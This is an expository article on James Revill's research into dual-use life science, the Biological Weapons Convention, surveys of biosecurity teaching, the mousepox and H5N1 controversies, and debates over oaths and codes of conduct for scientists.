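# James Revill on dual-use research in the life sciences and biosecurity education

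## Revill, the Biological Weapons Convention and the meaning of dual use

James Revill is a scholar of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty in force since 1975 that bans developing, producing and holding biological and toxin weapons. From 2006 he also wrote about life scientists who study diseases, crops or cells and have no interest in weapons. Their results could still help someone who wants such weapons, which specialists call the problem of dual use. Revill wanted to know how much scientists knew about this problem and whether teaching them about it would help.

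Revill came to dual-use research through the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). His doctoral thesis at the University of Bradford, *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention 2001-2006* (2011), covered five difficult years for the treaty. According to *James Revill*, his staff biography at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), he held research fellowships at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre and at the Landau Network-Centro Volta, a non-governmental organisation in Como, Italy. He then worked at the Harvard Sussex Program at the University of Sussex, and he now heads UNIDIR's programmes on weapons of mass destruction and space security. Nearly all the work on education listed on his University of Sussex page, *James Revill*, dates from 2006 to 2013. Most of his later publications listed there concern chemical weapons and compliance with the BWC.

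Revill's first co-author on education was Malcolm Dando, who had taught at the University of Bradford since 1978. From 1994 Dando led its research on preventing the spread of biological weapons, with Graham Pearson and Simon Whitby among the core staff. The group first worked on the Biological Weapons Convention and the history of state weapons programmes. Money for teaching scientists came later, including £350,000 from the Wellcome Trust in 2009, according to *Improving the effectiveness of the biological weapons non-proliferation regime*, the university's own account of its influence.

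### A ban on purposes

Article I of the BWC bans any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, if its type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, is used instead of a list of forbidden organisms. According to *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021), it serves both to make the ban comprehensive and to protect legitimate work. A vaccine maker may grow a dangerous bacterium, but growing the same bacterium for a weapon breaks the ban, as does building a weapon from an organism that did not exist when the convention entered into force in 1975.

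The drawback of this flexibility is that a laboratory's materials do not reveal their purpose. Two laboratories may hold identical strains and equipment and differ only in what their staff intend to do. Even judging whether a quantity is too large for its stated use takes someone who knows what such work normally requires. Scientists are therefore unusually important to this treaty. They are often the only people close enough to a project to notice that it has drifted towards prohibited work, and they can notice this only if they know that some work is prohibited.

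At the Second Review Conference in 1986, and again at the third and fourth, member states urged countries to include information on the BWC and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war, in "medical, scientific and military educational materials". Mancini and Revill (2008), in *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm*, cite these appeals and add that nobody had clearly established how far the appeals had reached practising scientists.

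In the 1990s diplomats focused mainly on verification, meaning ways to check that countries were complying. A special conference agreed a mandate for negotiations in September 1994, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) find it hard to avoid concluding that the two decades since were wasted.

A series of yearly meetings on narrower topics replaced the talks, ending in 2005 with codes of conduct for scientists. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil-society network, describes these meetings as a clear departure from earlier attempts to add declarations and inspections to the treaty. Politics probably explains much of the turn to scientists' conduct. Governments that could not agree to inspect one another could still agree that each should act at home, and a voluntary code did not require inspections.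 In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference went further and agreed to promote training for people with access to dangerous agents and for those with the knowledge to modify them. The second group is much larger, and physical controls such as locks and inventories do not cover it.

In his thesis, Revill found modest progress in these years on national legislation and on biosafety and biosecurity. Other parts of compliance remained "deeply divisive", and he saw too little evidence to speak of major progress. Education rose up the agenda partly because a stronger measure had failed.

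### Dual use, biosecurity and biosafety

"Dual use" once referred mainly to goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, which governments controlled through export licences. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces how the focus moved to research itself around 2004, when the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. In this later sense, dual-use research has a beneficial purpose, but someone could also use its results, materials or methods to cause harm.

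That definition covers a great deal of biology, so US policy adopted a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", for work that someone could directly misapply to create a significant threat. The terms "directly" and "significant" still leave much to judgement. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the label had failed to make clear which research might need extra scrutiny.

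"Biosecurity" is even harder to define, and Mancini and Revill call it "an essentially contested concept". They note that Australia also uses the word for keeping foreign pests and diseases out of its farms. Indonesia objected to a definition based on theft from laboratories, because dangerous pathogens are also easy to find in nature there. Mancini and Revill settled on measures against the "deliberate or inadvertent misuse of the biological sciences for malicious purposes", by which they meant bioterrorism and biological warfare. It is odd to call malicious misuse "inadvertent", but the word most likely refers to scientists who contribute to somebody else's malice without knowing it. Education is most obviously useful for such scientists.

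Biosecurity, as Mancini and Revill use the term, is broader than biosafety or laboratory biosecurity. Biosafety is the prevention of accidental infection or release, and laboratory biosecurity is the prevention of theft, loss and unauthorised access. If a group works on a dangerous virus, the cabinets and air filters that keep staff from catching it belong to biosafety, and the locks and inventories that keep anyone from removing a vial belong to laboratory biosecurity. Mancini and Revill's sense of biosecurity also includes whether the group should publish a method for making the virus more dangerous, which the other two terms do not cover.

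No single measure could cover all of this, and the usual name for the combination is the web of prevention. Accounts of its origin differ. Novossiolova and colleagues date the idea to the early 1990s, while Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout (2014), in *From Cases to Capacity*, credit the International Committee of the Red Cross, which launched an appeal on biotechnology and weapons in 2002. On the security side, Novossiolova and colleagues count four elements:

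- the treaties that prohibit the weapons;
- export controls, such as those that the 43 members of the Australia Group coordinate;
- counter-terrorism measures, including UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep such weapons from non-state groups;
- physical security and the management of dual-use research, which is where education and codes of conduct come in.

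Mancini and Revill caution that education is "not a silver bullet", and they support it largely because it helps other measures work. They cite Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, as saying that one of the main obstacles to biosecurity is that researchers tend to find it intrusive, counterproductive or insulting. Scientists who understand the reason for a rule may resist it less. Mancini and Revill also reason that a sophisticated weapon would probably need people with at least undergraduate training in the life sciences, so a university course would reach most of the relevant population before they specialise. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because if education works mainly by improving other safeguards, its own contribution can rarely be measured separately.

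### The mousepox study

Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, dates policymakers' interest in dual-use biology to 2001, when an Australian paper on mousepox was published and, some months later, anthrax letters were sent in the United States. The mousepox paper's history is a good test of the concept of dual use because nobody involved wanted a weapon.

Ron Jackson, a virologist, and Ian Ramshaw, an immunologist, were looking for a way to control the mouse plagues that damage Australian grain. According to the Atlantic Monthly's *Designer Bugs* (2002), they hoped to make mice infertile with an altered mousepox virus, which cannot harm people. In January 1998 they gave a new version of the virus to ten mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, and all ten were dead by the end of the month. By November they knew that the virus could also kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related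 to smallpox, against which vaccination is the main defence, and they saw at once that a similar change might enable smallpox to kill vaccinated people.

The deaths surprised the researchers, although they had told reviewers before the work began that the virus might kill the mice. They had added that this was unlikely because earlier test animals had been resistant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* records this, along with Jackson's remark that four earlier papers had described similar effects in pox viruses. Jackson was counting back from publication in 2001, so the team may not have been able to read all four before the experiment. The researchers had not considered what a dangerous mouse virus might imply about human disease. Two bodies reviewed the proposal, a biosafety committee at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency,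 and the government's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee. By Jackson's account, neither raised anything beyond routine containment.

Either committee could have asked what a hostile reader might learn from the work, though nothing suggests that this was part of its job. Jackson and Ramshaw could have paused after the first deaths and sought security advice before testing vaccinated animals. CSIRO, the government and the *Journal of Virology* could each have delayed the paper. The researchers did consult colleagues, including the smallpox experts Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the results. CSIRO's head then asked the government, which found no breach of the BWC and did not object. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, officials largely thought publication was safer because they worried that another group might make a similar change to a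 contagious virus without realising what could happen.

That is a respectable argument for a warning. The legal clearance, however, settled very little. The general purpose criterion permitted the research because its purpose was peaceful, but it does not cover what a stranger might later do with the published result. A teaching question in the Federation of American Scientists module is whether official approval cleared the two scientists of responsibility. It is hard to see how it could have done so entirely, since the early approvals dealt with containment and the question of misuse came up only once the results existed. But the same facts make it unfair to hold Jackson and Ramshaw solely responsible.

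### What the dilemma framing hides

Mousepox became a standard example of the "dual-use dilemma", in which a scientist's duty to do good conflicts with the duty not to enable harm. By 2014 Revill had doubts about this framing. A striking case shows students that well-meant work can have a second use, and gives them something to argue about. Edwards and colleagues accept that dilemmas are useful for raising awareness and teaching, but object to building governance around them.

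They argue first that scientists seldom experience a dilemma. They draw on Whitman's *When Dual Use Issues Are So Abundant*, a report for a Wellcome Trust project that Dando led, so the criticism came from within the Bradford programme. Whitman found it misleading to make practising scientists responsible for perceiving dilemmas. Researchers work within funding systems, career pressures and rules that they did not design, and they tend either to miss the issue or to treat it as someone else's business. The second argument is about legitimacy. If local committees judge experiments one at a time, nobody decides whether a whole line of research should go ahead, and a scientific community that has publicly identified only a handful of worrying experiments will struggle to convince outsiders that it can police itself.

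Their test case is H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, had produced forms of the virus that could spread between mammals through the air. In November 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended removing some details before publication. Under the dilemma model, this should have settled the matter, because a competent body had weighed the case and decided. But the editor of *Science* refused to cut anything until the government had a plan for sharing the missing details with legitimate researchers. The World Health Organization feared that the recommendation would damage agreements on sharing virus samples, and leading scientists disputed the board's technical reasoning. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which lasted more than a year.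 In 2012 the board reconsidered revised versions of both papers and backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

Edwards and colleagues point out that the pause came after the board's decision and the political row, and they take this as a sign that politics rather than conscience caused it. They also quote Fouchier's view that the research "should have been done, and should have been published". This is good evidence for their second argument, since the dispute plainly involved far more than one experiment and no single body could settle it. It is weaker evidence for the first, because Fouchier was defending his work during a public controversy, and his statements may not show what he had felt in the laboratory. The mousepox case also counts against the first argument. In the Atlantic Monthly account, Jackson and Ramshaw did not know how to handle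 their findings, or whether to publish them at all. They had a real dilemma, but it arose after the experiments, when the main choice left was whether to publish.

This suggests a slightly different criticism from the one in the 2014 paper. Dilemmas do occur, but the famous ones occur late, so a system that waits for them will focus on publication. Choices about what to fund and how to design a project come years earlier, when plans are easier to change but there is less to cause concern. Edwards and colleagues make a related point by extending responsibility to funders, universities, companies and publishers. Evans applies similar reasoning to benefits, arguing that a flu experiment can lead to better vaccination only if manufacturers, regulators and health services all do their part, so its value cannot be judged from the experiment alone.

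The debate continues. The article *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) keeps the older framing, which separates well-meaning researchers from those who repurpose their results. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) is closer to Edwards and colleagues. It calls for attention to how institutions organise and reward research, and warns that treating dual use as an accusation encourages silence.

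The 2014 paper is less helpful on what should replace case-by-case review. Its most concrete suggestion comes from Alexander Kelle, who proposed five points of intervention in synthetic biology, including the lead scientist and the research premises. The measures at each point range from awareness-raising to international agreements. Edwards and colleagues want decisions about whole lines of research to be made at a higher political level, but they do not say by which body.

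## What life scientists know and are taught

The case for teaching life scientists about misuse depends on how much they already know. Before Revill worked on this question, Dando and Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, asked scientists about it directly. Between October 2004 and May 2005 they held 25 seminars for university staff and students in the life sciences, 24 in the UK and one in Germany. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005) bases its analysis on two pilot seminars and 15 of the later ones.

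Interviews in 2002 and 2003 had suggested that few British life scientists were aware of dual use, so respondents to a questionnaire might never have heard of the subject. Dando and Rappert instead used an hour of a department's regular seminar series. They described the mousepox experiment and asked whether Jackson and Ramshaw should have done it, whether a journal should have published it, and whether national committees should review such work. They then let the audience argue and analysed the recordings.

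They found little evidence that participants saw biological weapons or bioterrorism as a substantial threat, thought life science research contributed to that threat, knew of the debate about dual-use research, or were familiar with the BWC. They wrote that it would have been "extremely unusual" for more than a tenth of an audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment, which had been published about four years earlier.

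Few scientists objected to the experiments that Dando and Rappert raised with them once they had heard the facts. Dando and Rappert had planned to start with the artificial synthesis of poliovirus, which they expected few people to oppose, and move on to the re-creation of the 1918 influenza virus, to see where objections began. Participants kept replying that somebody would do any experiment sooner or later, so stopping it in one place was futile. They also said that withholding results was pointless because they would get out through the internet or through staff who changed jobs. Yet some also said that publishing was fairly safe because other laboratories struggle to reproduce a method from a paper alone.

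Discussion tended to stop when the organisers directly challenged the idea of inevitability by comparing funding for tropical diseases with funding for biodefence. It went better when they waited for a participant to raise something relevant, such as funding, and then asked what it implied. This is a practical reason not to preach to scientists about misuse.

The finding on awareness is fairly strong, because so few people recognised even the best-known case. The evidence on attitudes is weaker, because Dando and Rappert counted how often they heard each argument, which reflects whoever chose to speak, and they never put their main questions to individuals. Not knowing about a problem is also different from disagreeing about the remedy. A virologist can learn from a lecture that the BWC exists and still hold the objection, which came up repeatedly and is a good one, that people with bad intentions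 would not submit their plans to a review committee.

The seminars later expanded to other countries. In *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, Millett, Dando and Shang count ninety seminars in 13 countries. They date the seminars to 2005, but the organisers had reported only 25 by May of that year, so the series probably ran for longer.

### The European survey

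Revill's own work began with a likely cause of this ignorance, the content of university courses. In 2008 Mancini and Revill examined 142 life science degree courses at 57 universities in 29 countries: the 27 members of the European Union at the time, Norway and Switzerland. They chose no more than four universities per country from world rankings, and added others where a country had none ranked. At each university they aimed for two undergraduate and two master's courses. Where possible, each pair included one course that taught laboratory skills someone could misuse, such as microbiology, and one in an applied subject, such as biotechnology.

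Mancini and Revill read the course descriptions online, using translation software for some 20 languages. They looked for modules on biosecurity, bioethics and biosafety, and for any reference to biosecurity, dual use, codes of conduct, or biological weapons and arms control. Then they wrote to about 300 course coordinators and lecturers, and telephoned some of them, to check the results and ask for opinions. Only 47 (16 per cent) replied. They put this down partly to lack of interest (one recipient answered that the subject was "not my 'cup of tea'") and partly to having written mainly in English.

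Only three universities offered a module specifically on biosecurity, and it was optional at all three. The other results are listed below by number of degree courses.

| Content | Found | Not found | Unclear or unavailable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bioethics module | 68 | 61 | 13 |
| Biosafety module | 27 | 88 | 27 |
| Reference to biosecurity | 37 | 33 | 72 |
| Reference to a code | 31 | 30 | 81 |
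| Reference to dual use | 29 | 33 | 80 |
| Reference to biological weapons, the BWC or arms control | 22 | nearly a third | over half |

Mancini and Revill found that a quarter of courses mentioned biosecurity, but for another half they could not tell, as the last column of the table shows. The true figure for their sample could therefore be anywhere between 26 and 77 per cent. They acknowledge this, and point out that a lecturer may discuss a topic without listing it in a course description. On the other hand, the results may overstate coverage, because lecturers who cared about biosecurity were probably more likely to reply. The sample also leaned towards leading universities, which may not be typical.

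Some lecturers counted a single mention of the subject, typically in one lecture, as a "reference". The three universities with modules also differed a good deal. The Jagiellonian University in Poland offered 30 hours on infectious diseases, biological weapons and bioterrorism, but as one of more than 150 modules that students could take. Uppsala's modules usually lasted two to four hours. The Vienna module existed because a lecturer there had spent several years in Iraq looking for biological weapons and told students about the scientists who had worked on them, so it depended on that lecturer staying.

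Several of the lecturers who replied welcomed the idea of teaching dual use, and one promised to add biological weapons and the BWC to an introductory course that year because of the enquiry. Others had no objection in principle but could not see where they would find the time, an explanation Mancini and Revill heard repeatedly. A few were dismissive. "I don't know how far this is serious," one wrote of dual use. Some also worried that the subject frightened some students or might give one of them ideas.

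The report gives too little attention to one reply from a leading university. The respondent said the department did no research with a potential biosecurity risk, so its course covered biohazards and general research ethics instead. But a department that waits until it has dangerous research to teach biosecurity will teach it too late, because students go on to work elsewhere and researchers may not foresee the risks of their own work. In 1997, Jackson and Ramshaw would probably have said that their research on mouse control posed no biosecurity risk either.

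Mancini and Revill proposed adding compulsory biosecurity teaching to existing modules, especially in bioethics, which would take less time than a new course. Bioethics was more common in undergraduate degrees (40 of 73) than in master's degrees (28 of 69), which suited their preference for reaching students early. But bioethics teaching was already crowded with stem cells, animal experiments, intellectual property and many other topics. Biosecurity could also be taught as part of biosafety, and the US National Academies judged that the biosafety community had engaged with dual use more than any other. However, separate biosafety modules were much rarer than bioethics modules, and learning to avoid infection does not necessarily lead students to think about misuse.

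National programmes may have raised life scientists' awareness of biosecurity. Two of the courses that discussed biological weapons or arms control did so because of national projects in the Netherlands and Sweden. Mancini and Revill noticed that awareness seemed higher where governments had taken the lead, and they asked BWC member states to declare compulsory biosecurity education valuable. But a handful of courses is weak evidence that the programmes raised awareness, and countries may have started projects because their scientists already cared about the issue.

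### Japan and the United Kingdom

The pattern also appeared in Japan. Revill, Mancini and colleagues (2009), in *Biosecurity education*, compared the European results with those of a Japanese survey. They concluded that governments' growing interest had yet to produce much activity among practising scientists, many of whom considered the topic irrelevant or less relevant.

In the UK, Revill examined degree courses, textbooks, research funders and the syllabuses for A-levels, the exams that most British students take before university. Revill reported in *Biosecurity and bioethics education* that many university lecturers in the life sciences saw little relevance in biosecurity. It was peripheral even in bioethics modules, which suggests that teaching more bioethics would not automatically mean teaching more biosecurity.

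Funders were the exception, since they had begun requiring grant applicants to consider dual use. Revill also thought that textbook authors might agree to mention that biological weapons are illegal, because they like to be up to date. Neither approach requires finding room in a full timetable. Funders also ask at a good time, before the work starts, but scientists who have never been taught about misuse may have little to write in response.

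### Teaching trials

Surveys could show what was missing but not whether lecturers could teach it. Mancini and Revill discussed this with biosecurity experts and life science lecturers at a workshop in Como in October 2008. Like Mancini and Revill, many participants favoured teaching undergraduates, though first-year students may not know enough biology to follow a case such as mousepox. Participants largely agreed that the teacher should be a life scientist, but most life scientists had never studied the subject themselves and would need material to teach from.

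The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Dual Use Education Module Resource* (2010) describes a set of 21 lectures with notes for the lecturer and links to references and videos. The Bradford and Como centres produced the set with Japan's National Defence Medical College. Lecturers could take what suited an existing course and turn it into a lecture, a seminar or a role-play, in which students argue from somebody else's position. Marie Chevrier, Dando and Rappert had already tried role-play on dual use with life science students, who generally enjoyed it. Large compulsory classes would have to split into smaller groups for role-play.

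In a later working paper, Mancini and Revill reported on tests of the material at universities around Europe. Students and faculty were generally unaware of dual use but interested in discussing it, and they debated how to balance security against research, secrecy and development. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2005 seminars, where many participants argued that nothing could be done. But the sample was also friendlier, because Mancini and Revill found their host universities through contacts made during the survey, and a lecturer who doesn't take the subject seriously is unlikely to invite a guest to teach it.

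The trials therefore show that the material can work where somebody wants it. They provide little evidence about the main obstacle, which was lecturers who had no time or no interest. Mancini and Revill seem to have recognised this, since they called for work with funding bodies, authors and publishers alongside teaching.

### Measuring success

In questionnaires after the lectures, approval was 99 per cent, but this is weak evidence that the lectures succeeded. People who have just spent an hour on a new and dramatic subject often say that it was worthwhile. Their answers cannot show what they will remember a year later, or whether they would handle an unexpected result differently.

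Mancini took up the problem in his own doctoral thesis. Mancini (2016), in *Education and Security*, evaluated teaching at four levels:

- reaction, or whether learners were satisfied;
- learning, or whether they know or can do something new;
- behaviour, or whether they act differently at work;
- result, which here means whether the risk of deliberate disease has fallen.

The 99 per cent figure is for the lowest level. Mancini gives several examples of learning, but describes the empirical results on behaviour and risk as "still scarce". Mancini had helped to run some of this teaching, and was writing thirty years after the 1986 review conference called for it.

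The scarcity of evidence that education prevents misuse is partly unavoidable. As Revill has pointed out, showing that it did so means proving a negative. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that their absence after a lecture course is almost no evidence that the course worked, and a scientist who quietly drops a risky idea leaves no record.

In *Developing Metrics and Measures for Dual-Use Education*, Revill started from a more basic problem, that projects had no clear baseline for measuring progress. He looked at how people evaluate business ethics, development aid, human rights training and environmental education, where the benefits are also diffuse and slow to appear. He considered several methods for dual-use education. A results framework sets out in advance what each activity should lead to and what would count as evidence of it. Social network analysis maps who is in touch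 with whom, and could show whether lecturers keep sharing material after a project ends. Impact analysis tries to establish what difference the project itself made. Revill wanted measures that were simple enough for policymakers but would still satisfy academics, and these aims conflict. The number of students taught, for example, is easy to report but measures effort rather than results.

Behaviour is probably the best level to aim for, because it is closer to prevention than an exam mark and easier to observe than risk. Researchers could use the funders' question that Revill found in the UK to compare what trained and untrained applicants write about misuse, ideally after choosing at random which departments receive the training first. Better answers would not necessarily mean better conduct, but they would be much more informative than a satisfaction survey.

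Ethics teaching is arguably worthwhile even if it doesn't change behaviour. If students leave able to recognise a dual-use problem and argue about it sensibly, the course has done what universities normally ask of a course. This is a reasonable defence of ethics teaching in general, but it doesn't do much to justify biosecurity education, which its supporters have presented to governments as a way of preventing weapons.

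### More recent evidence

Newer surveys suggest that teaching has not caught up. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) analysed survey answers from January and February 2022 by 127 researchers at one leading US university who manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. About 70 per cent of those asked had received training on laboratory accidents, but only 13 per cent had any on deliberate misuse, and 7 per cent on the release of information that others could misuse.

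The study's best idea was to ask people how often a typical scientist in their field should think about each risk, and then how often they did so themselves. The first answer gives something like the baseline that Revill had found missing. Most people fell short of the standard they had set. Of the 24 postdocs, students and staff who answered about deliberate misuse, only one thought about it as often as they said a typical scientist should. Faculty did better on accidents and information, but only one in seven met their own standard on misuse.

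Of these researchers, 82 per cent agreed at least slightly that considering the risk of deliberate misuse was unofficially their job, and 93 per cent said the same of information risks. That sounds very different from the seminars of 2005, but agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and most respondents thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from spending time on such risks. They also expected information risks to become more of a burden as a project went on, with ratings rising from 2.39 on a five-point scale at the design stage to 3.29 at writing and publication. This supports teaching students to think about misuse while they are still planning an experiment.

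Greene and colleagues split their sample and asked each person about only one kind of risk, so the 13 and 7 per cent each represent a handful of people. Nearly half of those invited did not respond, and Greene's team suspects that they were even less engaged than those who did, which seems likely. Most participants worked with fairly low-risk organisms. The results broadly fit those from Britain and Europe, but data from one American university cannot show whether awareness has risen or fallen since 2005.

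Millett and colleagues cite another survey from 2022, of people connected with iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Only 41 per cent understood the term "dual use", even though iGEM runs a safety and security programme for its teams. Over half said their university did not teach it. Over half the students were worried about misuse and keen to learn more, so a lack of student interest is probably not the main obstacle to teaching it.

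Education on dual use may be short of money. Millett and colleagues studied the biological projects of the Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against weapons of mass destruction. Between 2017 and 2022 its members spent over $1.6 billion on 311 projects. More than 80 of these trained laboratory staff in biosafety and biosecurity, while 30 included some education on dual use or responsible science. Members listed students or young professionals as the main focus of seven projects, which together cost less than $4 million, or about a quarter of one per cent of the total. Teaching costs little, so it would never take a large share, but this is very little for something that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have endorsed since 1986.

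Courses are plentiful. A free online course from the University of Bath and the consultancy Biosecure had attracted over 6,000 learners by early 2024, and a Kenyan university has launched a degree in biosafety and biosecurity. But Millett and colleagues complain that the efforts are scattered and often short-lived, and that no central body collects them or compares their quality.

Dando and Lijun Shang, who directs the Biological Security Research Centre at London Metropolitan University, want an International Biosecurity Education Network (IBSEN) to fill this gap. According to London Met (2025), charitable grants already fund a pilot network, and its founders hope to link it formally to the BWC before the treaty's next five-yearly review conference. They point to nuclear security, which has a similar education network, and to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which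 has an advisory board on education. The BWC has no comparable organisation, so a formal link would depend on agreement among its member states. A permanent network could at least ask students in many countries the same questions and survey those students again some years later, which none of the surveys since 2005 has done.

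## Oaths, codes and what should follow education

If teaching does not reliably change what scientists do, one option is to ask them for a commitment as well. BWC member states discussed codes of conduct for scientists in 2005, at a two-week meeting of experts in June and a five-day meeting in December. According to Science in Parliament's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons*, the states neither aimed nor expected to devise, negotiate or adopt a code that year.

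The chairman, the British ambassador John Freeman, gathered the experts' suggestions in *Synthesis of considerations, lessons, perspectives, recommendations, conclusions and proposals* (2005). One suggestion was for three layers: a statement of universal norms, more detailed codes from scientific bodies, and working rules for each institution. Codes would require scientists to refuse to work on biological weapons, to consider the foreseeable consequences of their research, and to tell others when unexpected results had security implications. They would also protect people who reported concerns, set sanctions for breaches and name a contact point, which would have helped Jackson and Ramshaw when their mice died in 1998.

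Freeman's paper lists "avoiding the need for more stringent and restrictive laws" among the benefits to explain to scientists to win them over. That gives scientists a reason to adopt a code, but also a reason to prefer a weak one that looks good enough to prevent stricter laws.

According to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*, the 87 countries at the December meeting cut much of Freeman's detail and dropped wording that specifically encouraged active implementation of codes. They agreed that adoption would be voluntary and that scientists would work out the content. Many developing countries wanted a less detailed text, and China's delegate, Hu Xiaodi, argued that countries at different levels of scientific development should write their own codes.

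The United Nations' *States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention conclude meeting* (2005) reports that states agreed codes should be simple, relevant, broad enough in scope, compatible with national law and regularly reviewed, and should not impede discovery. States also concluded that codes work best if people know and understand them. This is sensible, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to raise awareness through a code, because the code won't work unless people already have some awareness.

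### Four instruments

People who argue about codes often mean different things by the word. Rappert divided them into aspirational codes that set standards, advisory codes that give guidelines, and enforceable codes that make legal requirements, as Whitby, Tang and colleagues recount in *After COVID-19* (2020). Instruments also differ in who adopts them and what happens when someone breaks them. The distinctions below are rough, since many organisations use "code of ethics" and "code of conduct" interchangeably.

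| Instrument | Who adopts it | What happens on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oath | An individual, often at graduation | Usually nothing beyond shame or lost reputation |
| Code of ethics | A profession or academy, as a statement of values | Criticism from colleagues |
| Code of conduct | A professional body, employer or funder, as a description of expected behaviour | Nothing, unless the body can discipline people or withdraw money |
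| Binding rule | A legislature or regulator | Fines, loss of a licence or prosecution |

British medicine shows why the difference matters. About 70 per cent of UK medical schools use the Hippocratic oath, according to *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*. But the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, neither requires the oath nor records who has taken it. It relies instead on its own published standards, and a doctor who seriously violates them can lose the right to practise. Most life scientists don't have a licence that can be taken away. Canada raised the same difficulty in 2005, when it said people can derail a code by ignoring it "with no perceptible consequences to them".

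### The case for an oath

The year after the meetings, Revill and Dando (2006), in *A Hippocratic Oath for life scientists*, proposed that an oath could help to educate researchers about dual use. They start from four premises:

1. The life sciences are advancing rapidly, and people can use some of the results for destructive purposes.
2. Scientists have a special responsibility where dual use is concerned. Revill and Dando take this from the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies.
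3. Scientists need to be more aware of concerns about misuse.
4. Codes can support the BWC, but work best when people know and understand them, as member states had concluded.

The first premise is not enough to support the second. Scientists are not responsible just because somebody could misuse their results, unless they could have foreseen the misuse or done something about it. They often can, since they understand their own work better than anyone else does, but the second premise is weaker for a junior researcher who chose neither the project nor the journal.

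The case for an oath also depends on the premise that swearing one teaches something a code does not. This is plausible, because a university can adopt a code that no student ever reads, but students who take an oath have to say the words and may well ask what they mean. An oath at graduation would also reach students who would never choose an optional module on biosecurity.

How much an oath taught would depend on its wording. The biologist Lewis Wolpert quotes a pledge from the American student branch of Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned about weapons. Those who take it promise not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment. That promise would not have made Jackson and Ramshaw reconsider their work, because they intended no harm. Those who take the pledge also promise to "consider the ethical implications of my work before I take action",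 which is more demanding, but helps only if they recognise misuse as one of those implications. Somebody would have to explain this to students before the ceremony, and they would probably learn more from the explanation than from the oath.

### Window dressing and misused knowledge

In *Establishing a code of conduct in the life sciences* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2007), Laura Kahn dismissed an oath for life scientists as "nice window dressing" and doubted that the Hippocratic oath had made all doctors responsible. Kahn put more trust in laboratory supervisors and thesis advisers, who watch students for years, and thought that universities should refuse to graduate students who persistently behave irresponsibly.

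The best reply comes from Joseph Rotblat, the physicist and Nobel peace laureate, who had called for a scientists' oath in 1999. The Times Higher Education reported that Rotblat accepted a pledge would hardly be binding but thought it would make future scientists think hard before taking on potentially harmful research. If the aim is to educate, an oath can succeed without binding anyone. Kahn's alternative would also miss cases like that of Jackson and Ramshaw, who showed no bad character for supervisors to spot. Many supervisors also know too little about dual use to recognise the problem themselves.

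Kahn's objection still has some force, because a ceremony can make people think somebody has dealt with the matter. In the UK, 85 per cent of the public believe their doctors have taken the Hippocratic oath, and many would probably be surprised to learn how little it has to do with regulation. A university could similarly introduce an oath and assume it no longer needs a course.

Jean-Marie Lehn, who shared the 1987 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected on different grounds. When Ehsan Ullah, a medical researcher in Pakistan, asked him whether scientists needed an oath, Lehn replied, "Any knowledge can be misused." Ullah's account of the exchange appears in *Do scientists need an equivalent of the Hippocratic Oath* (Woodley, 2012).

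Lehn's premise is true, so scientists cannot reasonably promise never to produce knowledge that someone could misuse. But some knowledge, such as a method for making a virus overcome vaccination, is far more dangerous than most findings in biology. An oath can also concern purposes, as the BWC does. Lehn nearly agreed with this, saying of weapons that it would be "OK" if everybody took an oath and refused to do the research.

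The replies to Kahn and Lehn are in some tension. An oath against making weapons is easy to defend, but scientists who have no intention of making any would learn little from it. They would learn more from an oath to think about misuse, but such an oath is vague, so it would be hard to tell when someone had broken it.

Some scientists would nevertheless prefer an oath to a code. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, describe how the Swiss Academy of Sciences set out to write a code and consulted 46 scientists. Most doubted that it would be useful. Many disliked the restrictive tone of existing codes and asked how anyone would enforce one. Some suggested a single sentence, similar to the Hippocratic oath, committing scientists to the good of society. The academy eventually published an information brochure. This suggests that an oath would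 meet less resistance than a code, though perhaps only because it would require less of scientists.

### After education

Two years after proposing the oath, Revill and Dando (2008) asked in *Life scientists and the need for a culture of responsibility* what should come after education. They accepted that education was important, but compared life scientists with the antinuclear movement of the Cold War and concluded that scientists' networks in that period had "contributed much more than just education". They argued that the life science community had a great deal more to do.

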